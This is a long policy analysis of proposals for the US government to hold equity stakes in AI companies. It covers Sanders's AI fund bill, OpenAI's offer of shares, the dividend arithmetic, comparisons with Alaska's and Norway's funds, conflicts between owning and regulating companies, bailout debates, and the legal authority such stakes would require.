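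Axios asked whether diluting the shares held by pension funds and retirement accounts would take money from the same people the bill is meant to help. It would, but most of them would probably gain much more than they lost. If the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of shares in AI companies, as they do of all shares, the other nine-tenths would bear about $490 billion of the $7 trillion transfer, a one-time loss averaging roughly $1,600 each. Two yearly payments of $1,029 would more than cover that, but people would take the loss even if the payments never arrived.

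### What the AI developers earn

OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). By the end of November 2026, its annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had grown to $50 billion. But *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reported that this figure had barely moved in two months and was 20% below what the company had hoped for. OpenAI also had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in a single quarter. Internal documents that Lichtenberg cited in June had projected a loss of $14 billion for all of 2026, though that projection may have used a different measure of loss.

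Anthropic's finances are much stronger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that its revenue reached $17 billion that quarter, although growth slowed and the company returned to an operating loss. In the first half of the year, it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the company profitable and explains that it recorded an $80 billion loss because its own rising value increased the recorded value of notes it had sold to investors.

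xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, was much smaller. It lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, according to Lichtenberg. Nvidia and the large technology companies, by contrast, make huge profits.

### Dividends

The bill "authorizes" Congress to take 5% of the fund's average market value each year. An authorization only permits spending, so a later law would have to release the money. The fund would also need the cash, and at first it would own only shares.

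Dividends are the most obvious source of cash, and the Commission's directors could press companies to pay them. Private owners would receive as much as the public, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to get $350 billion.

The AI developers could not pay their part of this. Half of OpenAI is worth $426 billion, so the fund would need $21.3 billion a year from it, and OpenAI would have to pay $42.6 billion a year in dividends to all its shareholders. That is 85% of its annualized revenue, before it pays for staff or computing power. Anthropic would have to pay $87.5 billion a year, more than the $68 billion that a full year of sales at its third-quarter pace would bring in. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the IPO, which raised another $81 billion, enough in total to cover a little over two years of dividends. But Anthropic has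 also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute made a similar objection to the Trump administration's idea. He told Mueller that he did not expect dividends "in any normal sense for a very long time", and asked what a share in the companies would then mean. His objection is very strong against a stake in OpenAI alone, but weaker against Sanders's fund, because Nvidia and Microsoft could afford to pay dividends. Even so, large American companies typically pay dividends of little more than 1% of their market value a year. If every company in the fund paid 1%, the public would get $70 billion a year, or about $206 per person.

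When reporters asked Sanders what would happen if the companies never made a profit, he answered, "We will see what happens." He said the public could not lose money because "We're not buying it. We're getting it" (Munis quotes both remarks). Taxpayers would not have paid for the shares, but a family that had come to rely on $4,100 a year would lose that income if the payments stopped. His office's claim that the companies would bear any losses, "not the federal government", is also wrong about the shares, because the government would own half of them and its holding would lose value if their price fell.

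The bill's payout rule would widen the gap between the payments the fund owes and the money it receives. The Treasury would value an unlisted company using the price in its latest transaction, an appraisal or another reasonable method. Half of OpenAI would therefore add about $63 to each person's calculated payment, even if OpenAI paid the fund nothing. The valuation might also be doubtful, since Landymore reports that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target. An administration that wanted larger checks before an election would have a reason to prefer the old, higher price.

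### Selling shares

The fund could also raise cash by selling some of its shares. The bill seems to allow this, although Axios wrote that it does not.

To raise $350 billion a year, the fund would have to sell 5% of its shares annually. That amount is more than four times what Anthropic raised in the largest IPO ever. But the sales would average about $1.4 billion per trading day across many companies, and investors could probably buy that much without prices collapsing.

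The bigger drawback for Sanders would be the loss of votes, because selling shares to pay for the checks would shrink the public's half. If the fund started with 50% of a company and sold 5% of its remaining shares every year, it would have about 30% of the company after ten years and less than 25% after fourteen. Selling at that rate would never use up the whole holding, so the tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah is too pessimistic when he warns that the government would eventually run out of shares to sell and "there may be no revenue left" (Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*). If share prices rose by 5.3% a year, the payments would stay level, and if prices rose faster, the payments would grow.

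The fund could avoid this by selling shares back to the companies. If a company bought 5% of the fund's shares and 5% of everyone else's, the fund would still own half. Profitable technology companies buy back a lot of stock, so this could work at Nvidia. It would not help at OpenAI, which would need as much cash for the buyback as for a dividend.

Avi-Yonah considers two other ways to get money out of companies that do not pay dividends. The government could hold a golden share that lets it force them to pay, or it could take more shares as a tax every year. He doubts both, because forcing dividends would go beyond the ordinary shareholder powers the plan is supposed to rely on, and a yearly tax in shares could eventually leave the private owners with almost nothing.

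### Borrowing, derivatives and other taxes

Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, the law professors whose work inspired Sanders's bill, suggested in an article for the LPE Project that the government could also borrow against the stock. The fund could then pay households without giving up any votes. The bill doesn't explicitly give the Commission the power to do this.

Borrowing would work as long as the shares gained value faster than the debt grew. If the fund borrowed $350 billion a year for ten years, it would owe $3.5 trillion, plus interest. If its shares had meanwhile lost half their value and fallen to $3.5 trillion, repaying the loans would leave the public with nothing.

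Bearer-Friend and Polcz also mention derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. For example, the fund could sell investors the right to buy some of its Nvidia shares next year at 20% above today's price. The fund would get cash upfront, but if Nvidia doubled, it would have to sell those shares for far less than they were worth. This might raise a useful amount in some years, but it would give away part of the growth the fund was meant to capture for the public.

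Congress could also pay households from taxes or borrowing and keep the shares as an investment for later. That would require another law, because the bill provides for payments only from the fund. Congress could send the same checks without owning any shares, so the AI companies would not really be paying for them.

### The Alaska Permanent Fund

Alaska's fund avoids most of these problems because it began with cash. The state constitution requires at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties to go into the fund and bars lawmakers from spending this principal. Its managers invest the money in shares, bonds, property and private companies around the world. If oil prices fall, the fund receives less new money, but most of its existing investments do not depend on oil.

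Alaska's fund is also large relative to the state's population. Schena puts it at $91 billion, or about $123,000 for each of Alaska's roughly 740,000 residents. Sanders's $7 trillion would be about $20,600 for each American, and 5% of OpenAI would be $125.

Each year, Alaska can take out 5% of its fund's average value, as under Sanders's bill, but it calculates the average differently. It averages the fund's value over the first five of the previous six years, so lawmakers know the amount before the budget year starts and one bad year in the markets has a limited effect. Sanders's bill averages the month-end values of the year in which Congress would spend the money, so Congress would not know the exact amount until the last day of that year.

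Five percent of Alaska's fund is about $6,100 per resident, but the 2026 dividend is $1,200, according to Schena. Most of the rest helps pay for state government, especially when oil revenue is low. If Congress divided the money from Sanders's fund the same way, each American would get about $200 a year instead of $1,029.

Alaska's dividend also varies because of politics. The state began paying it in 1982 and for decades mostly followed a formula based on the fund's earnings, but since 2016 governors and legislators have argued over the amount almost every year. The dividend fell by 60% between 2022 and 2023, though the fund's value did not fall by nearly as much. Sanders's bill would likewise leave the payment to Congress, so households could get smaller checks because AI companies did badly or because lawmakers chose to spend the money elsewhere.

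### If AI shares fell

A fund that owned only AI companies would pay less as soon as their share prices fell. The table starts from Sanders's estimate. Its last row uses the fall between March 2000 and October 2002 in the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies.

| Fall in AI share prices | Value of the fund | Yearly payout at 5% | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |
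| 25% | $5.3 trillion | $263 billion | $772 |
| 50% | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $515 |
| 78% | $1.5 trillion | $77 billion | $226 |

If only a fifth of the fund's money were in AI companies and everything else held steady, a 50% fall in AI shares would reduce the payment by 10%, to $926. In practice, a broad fund would lose more because AI companies now make up a large part of the stock market.

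Dean Baker, an economist who usually agrees with Sanders, thinks a crash is likely. He points out that Nvidia's value peaked at roughly 20% of American GDP, while Microsoft's peaked at less than 6% in the technology bubble of the late 1990s (Baker, in *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders's AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). This shows how much investors expect from Nvidia, but it doesn't prove them wrong. Nvidia sells many of its products abroad, so its value doesn't depend only on the American economy.

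If Nvidia was worth about $5 trillion in June, its fall to $3.6 trillion by November 19 would have reduced the fund's value by $700 billion and each person's annual payment by about $103. Anthropic's rise from $965 billion to $1.75 trillion would have added back about $58 of that payment. Owning many AI companies therefore offers some protection when one takes business from another.

Spreading a fund across AI companies offers much less protection if customers decide they need less AI. The British magazine Prospect gives the example of Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would spend the money on Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI ran short of money, Nvidia could lose both a large customer and part of its investment, and a fund that owned half of each company would lose money on both stakes.

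A fund that holds only AI shares could still be useful as insurance against job losses from AI. It would pay the most when AI companies were most successful, which might be when their products were replacing the most workers. If AI disappointed investors, the payments would shrink, but fewer people would have lost their jobs to it. A fund of ordinary shares and bonds would provide less of this insurance. The insurance would fail, though, if competition kept the developers' profits low or a crash in AI shares caused a recession.

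### Taxing profits instead

Avi-Yonah, drawing on earlier work by Baker, compares the existing corporate tax to a partnership. The government shares in a company's profits and losses but has no vote. It takes 21% of the company's profit, and the company can subtract a loss from later profits to reduce the tax on them. OpenAI's operating loss of about $21 billion in 2025 could eventually save it up to $4.4 billion in tax this way.

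Suppose a company makes a profit of $100 billion, pays $21 billion in tax and gives the remaining $79 billion to its shareholders. A 5% public stake would bring in another $3.95 billion. Congress could collect almost the same amount by raising the company's tax rate from 21% to 25%. A 50% stake would bring in $39.5 billion, as much as raising the tax rate to 60.5%. If the company reinvested the $79 billion instead, the government would still collect $21 billion in tax, but its stake would bring in no cash that year.

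Equity does better than the corporate tax when a company becomes valuable years before it makes a profit and owes income tax, as Bearer-Friend and Polcz point out in *Sharing the Algorithm*. A 5% stake in Anthropic was worth about $48 billion in June and would have been worth more than $80 billion after the IPO, even after dilution from the shares Anthropic sold in it. The corporate tax could not have captured that gain. Shares also give the public a claim on a company's worldwide business, and the company cannot make them worthless by moving its profits on paper to a lower-tax country.

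The government would take on more risk in return, because the fund would depend on a few dozen companies in one industry, while tax revenue comes from thousands of companies in every industry. The government would also have a reason to protect the companies, as Sanders and Schneier warn. If a further $5 trillion rise in Nvidia's value added $2.5 trillion to a public fund, Congress would find it harder to pass a safety rule that slowed chip sales.

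If the government mainly wanted to send everyone $1,000 a year, a higher corporate tax would be more dependable than a stake. The tax raised roughly $450 billion in 2025. Collecting another $350 billion would require a rate of about 37%, slightly above the 35% that applied until 2017, if companies did not change their behavior. Companies would look for ways to avoid some of the tax, and other industries would pay for a problem that Sanders blames on AI. But the government would receive cash without having to sell anything.

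Baker would combine the two methods by having every company pay its tax in non-voting shares. At a 25% tax rate, the government would own 25% of each company and receive a quarter of any dividends. This would spread the risk over the whole economy and give Trump or any later president no votes to misuse. It would still have the weakness Rinehart described, because a profitable company that kept all its earnings would pay the government nothing that year, whereas today it owes 21% in cash.

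## Whether government can own AI companies and regulate them

A government that owned part of OpenAI could still delay its models, order safety tests and fine it for breaking the law. Any of these could lower the company's share price and the value of the government's stake. Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at Public Knowledge, a technology advocacy nonprofit, told NOTUS that acting as "a shareholder and a regulator at the same time" would create substantial conflicts of interest. She feared that officials would become less willing to impose safety rules, or enforce existing ones, if doing so cost the government money.

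A real example came a month later, when the Financial Times reported on July 2 that OpenAI had offered the government a 5% stake. The White House was still deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models, and Axios pointed out that a stake would give the government "a vested interest" in that decision. Altman had just written in the Financial Times that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules", and he was offering shares to the administration that was making them.

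### Delaying a model

Suppose officials find that a new OpenAI model is very good at breaking into computer networks and consider delaying its release by six months. Investors expect customers to leave for competitors, so the delay would cut the company's value by 5%, or $42.6 billion at the March valuation.

If a delay cost OpenAI's shareholders $42.6 billion, a government with a passive 5% stake would lose $2.1 billion on its shares, or about $6 for each American. It would probably lose more in tax. If OpenAI eventually paid the full 21% corporate tax, which leaves shareholders 79 cents of each dollar of profit, the Treasury would lose about $11.3 billion. The stake would therefore add only about a fifth to the financial interest the government already has through the tax.

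But officials can ignore lost future taxes much more easily than a falling share price. Trump boasts about the Intel stake in nearly every interview on the subject, and he would notice if a regulator's decision cut the value of a similar stake by $2 billion. The pressure would be worse if one department both held the shares and made the regulatory decisions. Lutnick's Commerce Department contains the office that tests AI models, and the department lifted the export controls on Anthropic in July. Lutnick also wanted a sovereign wealth fund to hold any AI shares, though nobody has reported that his department would run it.

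With the 50% stake in Sanders's bill, the public's shares would lose $21.3 billion in the same delay, nearly twice the lost tax. The government could also stop the release through the votes of the directors chosen by his Commission, if they had a majority on the board.

The government's directors might instead read the test results, decide that the risk was acceptable, and vote to release the model. A regulator who then blocked it would be telling the public's own representatives that they were wrong. If the regulator allowed the release and criminals used the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the government would have to investigate a decision that its own directors had made. Officials might be slow to publish what they found, even if the fund had never paid anyone.

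Owning shares in only one company could also make regulators too strict with the others. If the government held 5% of OpenAI and nothing else, delaying Anthropic's next model would send customers to OpenAI and raise the value of the public's shares. Equal stakes in every leading developer would mostly remove this incentive, but the government would still lose money on any rule that slowed the whole industry.

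Quartz, a business news site, suggested that American allies could come to distrust a partly state-owned OpenAI for the same reasons Washington gave for distrusting Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. If a European regulator fined the company, American officials would have a financial reason to object.

### Votes instead of rules

Purser's objection depends on the government behaving like an ordinary investor. Sanders wants it to own half of each company so that it can do things an ordinary investor would not. His office says these include blocking harmful decisions and slowing AI down. An owner willing to accept a lower share price for a safer model has much less of a conflict between owning a company and regulating it.

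Wilkins and Tucker defend public equity on similar grounds, but care even less about the money. At current valuations, they expect dividends of only tens of billions of dollars a year, which they call "not that much" for the federal budget. Their main concern is democracy. A public director could stop managers from pushing programmers to produce misleading AI content for a quick profit, or vote to power a data center with wind instead of gas. Wilkins and Tucker call this "more fine-tuned control", a phrase from Matt Bruenig, who runs the People's Policy Project. The phrase is fair, since no regulator could write a rule for every such decision.

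They also think ownership is faster. Under Biden, officials took two years to commit the money in the Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund, a climate program, and Trump ended it before the recipients had the money. An equity deal can be finished in weeks. That is good evidence that officials can acquire shares quickly from a willing company, but Sanders's plan would need an act of Congress, dozens of corporate break-ups and probably years of lawsuits before anybody could vote the shares.

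The Commission's votes could also influence only the companies in its fund, while a safety law can apply to a start-up with $50 million in sales or a foreign developer with American customers. The Commission would be banned from coordinating competitors, though the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce that ban when every public director would be pursuing the same goals. If the ban worked, the Commission would struggle to slow the whole industry, and the country would still need a regulator.

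Sanders seems to accept that the government would both own AI companies and regulate them, because the bill he proposed with Greg Casar in September would require companies to get federal approval for advanced systems. If both of his bills passed, the government would own half of each developer and license the developers' products. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue the licenses and the Commission would vote the shares, so different officials would do the two jobs. But Congress would both write the department's budget and decide how to spend the fund's money.

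Sanders's case is weaker on this point than Wilkins and Tucker's. He promises both to slow the companies down and to pay every American $1,000 a year from their value. Once families were used to the payment, a member of Congress who supported a long delay would have to explain the smaller checks, and could easily decide to pressure the Commission instead. Wilkins and Tucker expect little money from public ownership, so their version would create less of this pressure.

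### When the president changes

Wilkins and Tucker worry that a centrist administration might refuse on principle to vote against a company's managers, which would make the shares useless for controlling the company. They also worry that a MAGA administration might use the shares to fight environmental standards. Alaska's legislature has been considering a bill that would push the state's oil fund in that direction. Companies in which Trump has bought stakes already warn investors in their securities filings that a later administration may want something different from them.

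The U.S. Senate bill would delay a new president's influence but not prevent it. Suppose a Democratic president signed a similar law in 2029 and filled all seven seats on the Commission that year. Their five-year terms would end in 2034, so a Republican taking office in January 2033 would have to wait about a year to replace the members, unless he could show neglect or malfeasance. The new members could then change how the fund voted at every company's next shareholder meeting.

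To drop a formal safety rule, an agency usually has to publish its reasons, invite comments and defend the change in court. A shareholder can reverse its vote the next year without giving a reason. The Commission would have to publish its votes, but could take up to three months to do so. Wilkins and Tucker are attracted by how quickly the government could act as a shareholder, but a later president could undo their policies just as quickly.

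### Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and General Motors

The federal government's one long experience of running companies it also regulates is with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from banks and guarantee them for investors. Private shareholders owned both companies outright until the housing market collapsed, and they still own some of the shares. In September 2008 the companies' regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, took control of them, and the Treasury promised to cover their losses in return for a special class of shares and the right to buy 79.9% of the ordinary stock. The agency has both regulated and managed the companies ever since.

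In 2012 the agency and the Treasury agreed that the companies would hand over nearly all of their profits. A regulator concerned with safety would have wanted them to keep some profit as a cushion against future losses, especially since they backed roughly $5 trillion of mortgages. They had almost no cushion until 2019, when officials began to let them build one. By then they had paid the Treasury about $300 billion, having received $191 billion from it. The government did well as an owner by leaving the companies weaker than a careful regulator would have liked, which is very close to what Purser fears. This happened even though the Treasury and the agency were separate bodies.

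The two companies also show how quickly a new president can change who is in charge. In March 2025 Trump's new head of the agency, Bill Pulte, removed many of their directors and made himself chairman of both boards while also regulating the companies. Congress had tried to protect the head of the agency from dismissal by the president, much as Sanders would protect his commissioners, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2021. The ruling concerned an agency with a single head, whereas Sanders's commission would have seven members.

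The evidence from the rescue of General Motors is more mixed. The Treasury owned about 60% of the company in February 2010, when Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood told owners of recalled Toyotas to stop driving them, then withdrew the advice. Some of Toyota's defenders suspected the government was helping its own carmaker. Toyota later admitted misleading customers about safety defects and paid $1.2 billion to settle a criminal case, so officials had good reason to be tough regardless of who owned GM.

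GM had a deadly defect of its own, an ignition switch that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. In 2010, while the Treasury was a shareholder, the safety regulator looked at crashes involving the airbags but did not open a formal investigation. GM recalled the cars in February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last shares. Despite the suspicious timing, government ownership may not explain the delay. The regulator had also declined to open an investigation in 2007, before the government owned any of GM, and GM employees had concealed the problem. The Obama administration also raised fuel-economy standards for all carmakers twice while it owned GM stock. That is hard to explain if officials were mainly protecting their investment, though GM had needed the government too badly to resist much.

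Research covering many companies supports Purser more clearly. Edwards and Waverman (2006) studied the fees that new telephone companies in 15 European countries paid to connect calls to the old national companies' networks. Regulators let an old company charge higher fees when the state owned more of it, which protected the company from competition. The effect was smaller in countries where the regulator was more independent of the government. Many of the old companies also had private shareholders, so they are a fairly good comparison for a partly public OpenAI.

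Konisky and Teodoro (2016) found that public facilities in the United States, including power plants and water utilities, broke clean air and drinking water laws more often than private ones, and that regulators were less likely to penalize the public ones. Most of the public facilities belonged to cities or other local governments and had no private investors, so the finding is weaker evidence about a 5% stake. A mayor who has to raise water bills to pay a fine is also in a different position from the managers of a company worth $852 billion. Still, the two studies reached similar results, and neither suggests that owning a company makes a government regulate it more strictly.

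### The quarrel over a backstop

An owner may also be reluctant to let a company fail. The dispute about rescuing AI companies began in early November 2025, before the public knew that Altman had offered shares, with Sarah Friar's remark about federal guarantees. She had called them a "backstop", and then wrote on LinkedIn that the word had "muddied the point". David Sacks, who was still Trump's AI adviser, answered the next morning that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". According to The Blaze, a conservative outlet, he wrote that the United States had at least five leading developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reported that unnamed officials said on November 7 that the administration had no plans to consider a backstop.

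Sacks's argument is good if OpenAI loses to Anthropic, but much weaker if investors lose faith in all five companies at once. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had the second case in mind when she opposed a bailout "should this bubble pop". Quartz called her the first prominent Democrat to take that position. It also reported JP Morgan's estimate that spending on data centers and their equipment had helped the American economy grow by 1.1%. As more of the economy depends on this spending, it becomes harder for a president to do nothing when it stops.

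On November 18, 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Sacks and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, asking for assurances that the government would not rescue AI companies, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI had denied wanting a bailout. FedScoop, a site that covers government technology, reported that Warren suspected the company of "a deliberate strategy to entangle itself with the federal government" and the economy until officials had no choice but to rescue it.

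Warren's evidence was mostly about OpenAI's debts and its deals with suppliers, some of which invest in the company and then sell to it. In a second letter, sent to OpenAI in January 2026, she also cited a request the company had made to Kratsios the previous October. It asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, and to offer loans or guarantees to manufacturers in the supply chain. This was ordinary lobbying for subsidies, and is far from proof that OpenAI planned to be rescued. Warren did not object to subsidies as such. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quoted her as calling loan guarantees "important tools", provided that taxpayers did not take the risks while executives and investors got rich.

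In June 2026 the talks about shares gave Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, a new reason to worry. If the government owned part of OpenAI or Anthropic, it would have an incentive to rescue the company in a crisis and to go easy on safety rules in the meantime. She pressed for a hearing with Bessent and Lutnick. Bessent's position was particularly awkward because, as Treasury secretary, he leads the Financial Stability Oversight Council, the group of regulators that is supposed to prevent financial crashes, and he was also helping to decide where the AI shares should go.

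### Whether a stake is itself a rescue

Quartz reported that some people saw the plan for donated shares as "a bailout dressed up in the language of populism". The plan had become public in a week when AI-related stocks lost more than a trillion dollars. But a donation gives the company no cash. Intel received $8.9 billion when the government took its stake, whereas OpenAI would have donated shares worth $42.6 billion and formally received nothing in return.

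OpenAI might be able to borrow at lower interest rates if lenders came to believe that Washington would never let it fail. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had this advantage for decades. Their bonds stated that the government did not guarantee them, but investors assumed it would step in, which is estimated to have lowered the companies' interest rates by about 0.4 percentage points. If OpenAI borrowed $100 billion on similar terms, it would save $400 million a year. Giving away $42.6 billion of stock for that saving would be a very bad deal unless the company thought it had a real chance of needing a rescue.

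The larger the government's stake in a company, the stronger its incentive to rescue it, so on this point Sanders's plan is more dangerous than Altman's. Suppose OpenAI runs out of money, and a federal grant of $50 billion would leave its shares worth $300 billion instead of nothing. A government with 5% of the company would spend $50 billion to save shares worth $15 billion. A government with half would save shares worth $150 billion, and could describe the rescue as a profitable investment.

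The government does not need to own a company to bail it out, however. In 2008 it rescued the investment bank Bear Stearns, the insurer AIG, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac without owning shares in any of them beforehand, because officials feared their failure would harm everyone else. Warren's concern about entanglement therefore matters more than whether the government holds a stake. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, Sherer urges policymakers to prepare now for the demands AI companies would make in a crash.

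AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that the bailout has already started. It lists federal investment in AI companies, tax credits for data centers, help with foreign sales, and a $1 billion loan to reopen the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will supply power to Microsoft. But the institute defines a bailout as support that keeps a company or industry from collapsing, and Microsoft was not close to collapse. These measures are subsidies, though they could become more like a bailout if AI companies came to depend on them.

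### What the no-bailout clause covers

Sanders anticipated the problem. His bill has a section headed "No bailout", which bars giving any "amounts in the Fund" to an insolvent firm, whether or not it is an AI company, or using them to prevent such a firm's failure. For example, the Commission could not sell Nvidia shares to pay OpenAI's debts, or use dividends to save a bank that had lent too much to data centers.

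The clause restricts only the fund's money. Congress could still pass a taxpayer-funded rescue, the Energy Department could guarantee a loan, and the Pentagon could sign a generous contract. The public would own half of the rescued company, so the fund would gain from help it was forbidden to give. The Commission might also help a struggling company without spending the fund's money, for example by having its directors at Nvidia vote to sell OpenAI chips at a discount. A later Congress could repeal the clause during a crisis, when it would matter most.

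House Democrats have since sought to rule out bailouts more broadly. On October 28, Casar and Representative Maxine Waters of California presented a resolution against federal rescues of AI companies and of financial institutions that fail because they invested in AI. They want failing companies to go through bankruptcy, where a business can restructure its debts and keep operating or sell its assets to repay its creditors. Households and workers would get help directly. Luckey (2026), in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*, notes that the measure is nonbinding and would not change existing financial assistance laws. The resolution covers all public money, whereas Sanders's clause would be legally binding but applies only to the fund.

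Neither would stop the government from helping a company before it is in trouble. In late November, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, called the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act part of a White House plan to protect AI from "economic reality". Like the AI Now Institute, they use the word "bailout" loosely, but they are right that the government can do a great deal for AI companies without voting on a rescue.

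### Safeguards

Governments have tried several ways to separate ownership from regulation. In the bank rescues of 2008, the Treasury mostly took shares that normally carried no votes. Non-voting shares keep officials from directing a company, but the government still has the financial interest that worried Purser. Dean Baker's plan for companies to pay their taxes in non-voting shares would also leave that interest, but because the government would hold a similar percentage of every company, it would have little reason to favor AI.

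The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put the government's stake of nearly 80% in AIG into an independent trust, whose three trustees voted the shares. Two months later, AIG paid $165 million in bonuses to staff in the division whose losses had nearly destroyed it. The trust had kept politicians away from the votes as intended, but the public disliked the result, and members of Congress were furious that a company owned by taxpayers could pay the bonuses.

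Norway divides the work further. Its finance ministry sets the rules for the oil fund, the central bank invests the money and votes the shares, and a separate council advises on which companies are too unethical to own. Norway also avoids most of the conflict by investing the fund only abroad, so its regulators seldom supervise the companies in it. An American fund that owned shares in American AI companies would lack that protection. Financial interests still influence Norway's decisions. In November 2025, its parliament suspended the ethical exclusions after the finance minister warned that they might force the fund to sell the largest American technology companies.

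| Safeguard | Problem it leaves | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Shares without votes | Officials still lose money when a rule lowers the price | Baker; unspecified in Altman's and Trump's plans |
| Independent manager | Presidents eventually choose new managers | Sanders |
| Published votes and conflict-of-interest rules | The public learns of a bad vote only afterwards | Sanders |
| Investments across the whole economy | The public gets less of the gain from AI | OpenAI's April paper; Bessent, if accounts held only index funds |
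| Citizens own the shares themselves | Voters may dislike rules that lower the price | Bannon, on the most natural reading |

Sanders proposes more safeguards than anyone else, and he needs more because he wants the public to hold half of the votes. His bill still doesn't fully separate the government's roles as owner and regulator. The Commission would sit inside the Treasury, whose secretary leads the council that watches for financial crashes. It would also have to consult the labor secretary, who enforces workplace law, on how to manage the fund. The bill doesn't say whether the public's directors may talk to the officials who regulate their companies. Allowing this would help regulators hear about dangerous projects early, but it might also put them under pressure to protect the fund. A ban would remove much of the benefit of having public directors.

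The 5% stake OpenAI offered would not require that choice. A passive shareholder has no directors on the board and no inside information to pass on, so Congress could bar whoever managed the shares from contacting AI regulators, and nothing useful would be lost. The reports of OpenAI's offer do not mention such a rule.

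## What the law allows and what Congress would have to pass

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Even if OpenAI donated its shares, officials would need legal authority to accept them, keep them and pay the income to households. In June, a Reuters explainer carried by The Financial Express described two other ways the government could get shares. It could exchange federal money for them, as it did with Intel, or collect them as a tax. Officials have already tried the first without Congress, but the second would need a new law that could survive in court.

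### A gift of shares

The Treasury secretary can already accept donated stock from people who want to reduce the national debt, but he must sell it and use the money for that purpose. If OpenAI gave its 5% this way, the debt would fall by about 0.1% and nobody would receive an AI dividend.

Other laws let the Treasury and Commerce departments hold gifts that help with their own work. Bessent could argue that Trump Accounts are part of Treasury's work, because his department runs them. Lutnick would find it harder to explain how paying households helps Commerce do its work. A court might also doubt that Congress meant these general gift laws to support a $42.6 billion investment fund.

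Hamza Chaudhry told Nolan that the administration would probably need permission from Congress to hold the shares, unless it used an existing or new body affiliated with the government. Creating a new body would be difficult because the Government Corporation Control Act requires an agency to get specific permission from Congress before setting up a corporation to act for it. In September 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* applied this rule to a nonprofit that the Commerce Department had helped create to oversee chip research. The opinion concluded that an agency cannot avoid this requirement by having private people incorporate the body, even if the agency gives up control afterwards. Trump's lawyers would have to explain why an AI fund was different. According to Leddy, DeHaven has pointed out that Trump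 could not create the fund by executive order either.

OpenAI could avoid these problems by giving the shares to an independent charity that paid the public. This would need no vote in Congress, but the government would own nothing and the charity's trustees would decide who got the money.

Paying a dividend from government-owned shares would be a separate problem. Officials must normally deposit money they receive in the Treasury, and the Constitution lets them spend it only if Congress has appropriated it. Fortune noted that income from the government's existing stakes goes back to the government without being set aside for a particular use. Without a new law, dividends from OpenAI would probably do the same.

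The LPE Project also warned that this administration or the next could undo a voluntary agreement without consulting the public. A later Congress could repeal a law too, but only in a public vote.

### What directors may give away

Delaware law lets companies donate to the public welfare if the gift is reasonable, and OpenAI's directors would have to show shareholders that the $42.6 billion gift meets that standard. In *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* (1969), a Delaware court upheld a company's gift of roughly half a million dollars to a charity. The judge used the limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, then 5% of a company's income, as a guide. OpenAI has no profit, so its gift can't be measured that way.

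OpenAI's directors could answer that the gift would win public goodwill and make a harsher law less likely. They could defend it more easily than Alphabet's directors could because OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, whose board must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose. Delaware also requires a company to receive something in return for new shares, but a token price or another benefit can be enough. Shareholder approval would make the gift much safer legally.

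### Shares in exchange for federal money

Congress has given a few agencies clear authority to own shares. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, by a former defense official, names the International Development Finance Corporation and the Small Business Administration. Congress also supported In-Q-Tel, a venture firm the CIA created to invest in technology for intelligence work. None of them was designed to hold a large stake in OpenAI for the benefit of households.

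The administration has based many of its roughly 30 deals on laws that authorize grants and loans to companies, or purchases from them, including the CHIPS Act and the Defense Production Act, which supports industries needed for national defense. The former official called this reading of the laws "potentially illegal", although she thought stakes could be useful if Congress set rules for them. Lawfare reported that the administration had never publicly explained its legal authority for the Defense Department's stakes. Employ America's *Evaluating a new tool* proposes that officials establish a defensible legal basis before considering whether a stake is the best policy.

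Axios thought a deal with the AI developers would probably need an act of Congress because the CHIPS Act does not cover them as it covered Intel. Officials might also have to ask Congress for new money, which they avoided doing in the Intel deal, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* explains.

Loans may give the government a better legal basis for taking stakes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Outdated Budget Rules Are Holding Back American Industrial Policy* reports that many recent stakes are warrants attached to ordinary government loans, and that some agencies have strong legal grounds for demanding them. An agency that financed a power plant for a data center might be able to ask for warrants. But the borrower would often be a power company, and the public would then hold warrants in that company rather than in OpenAI.

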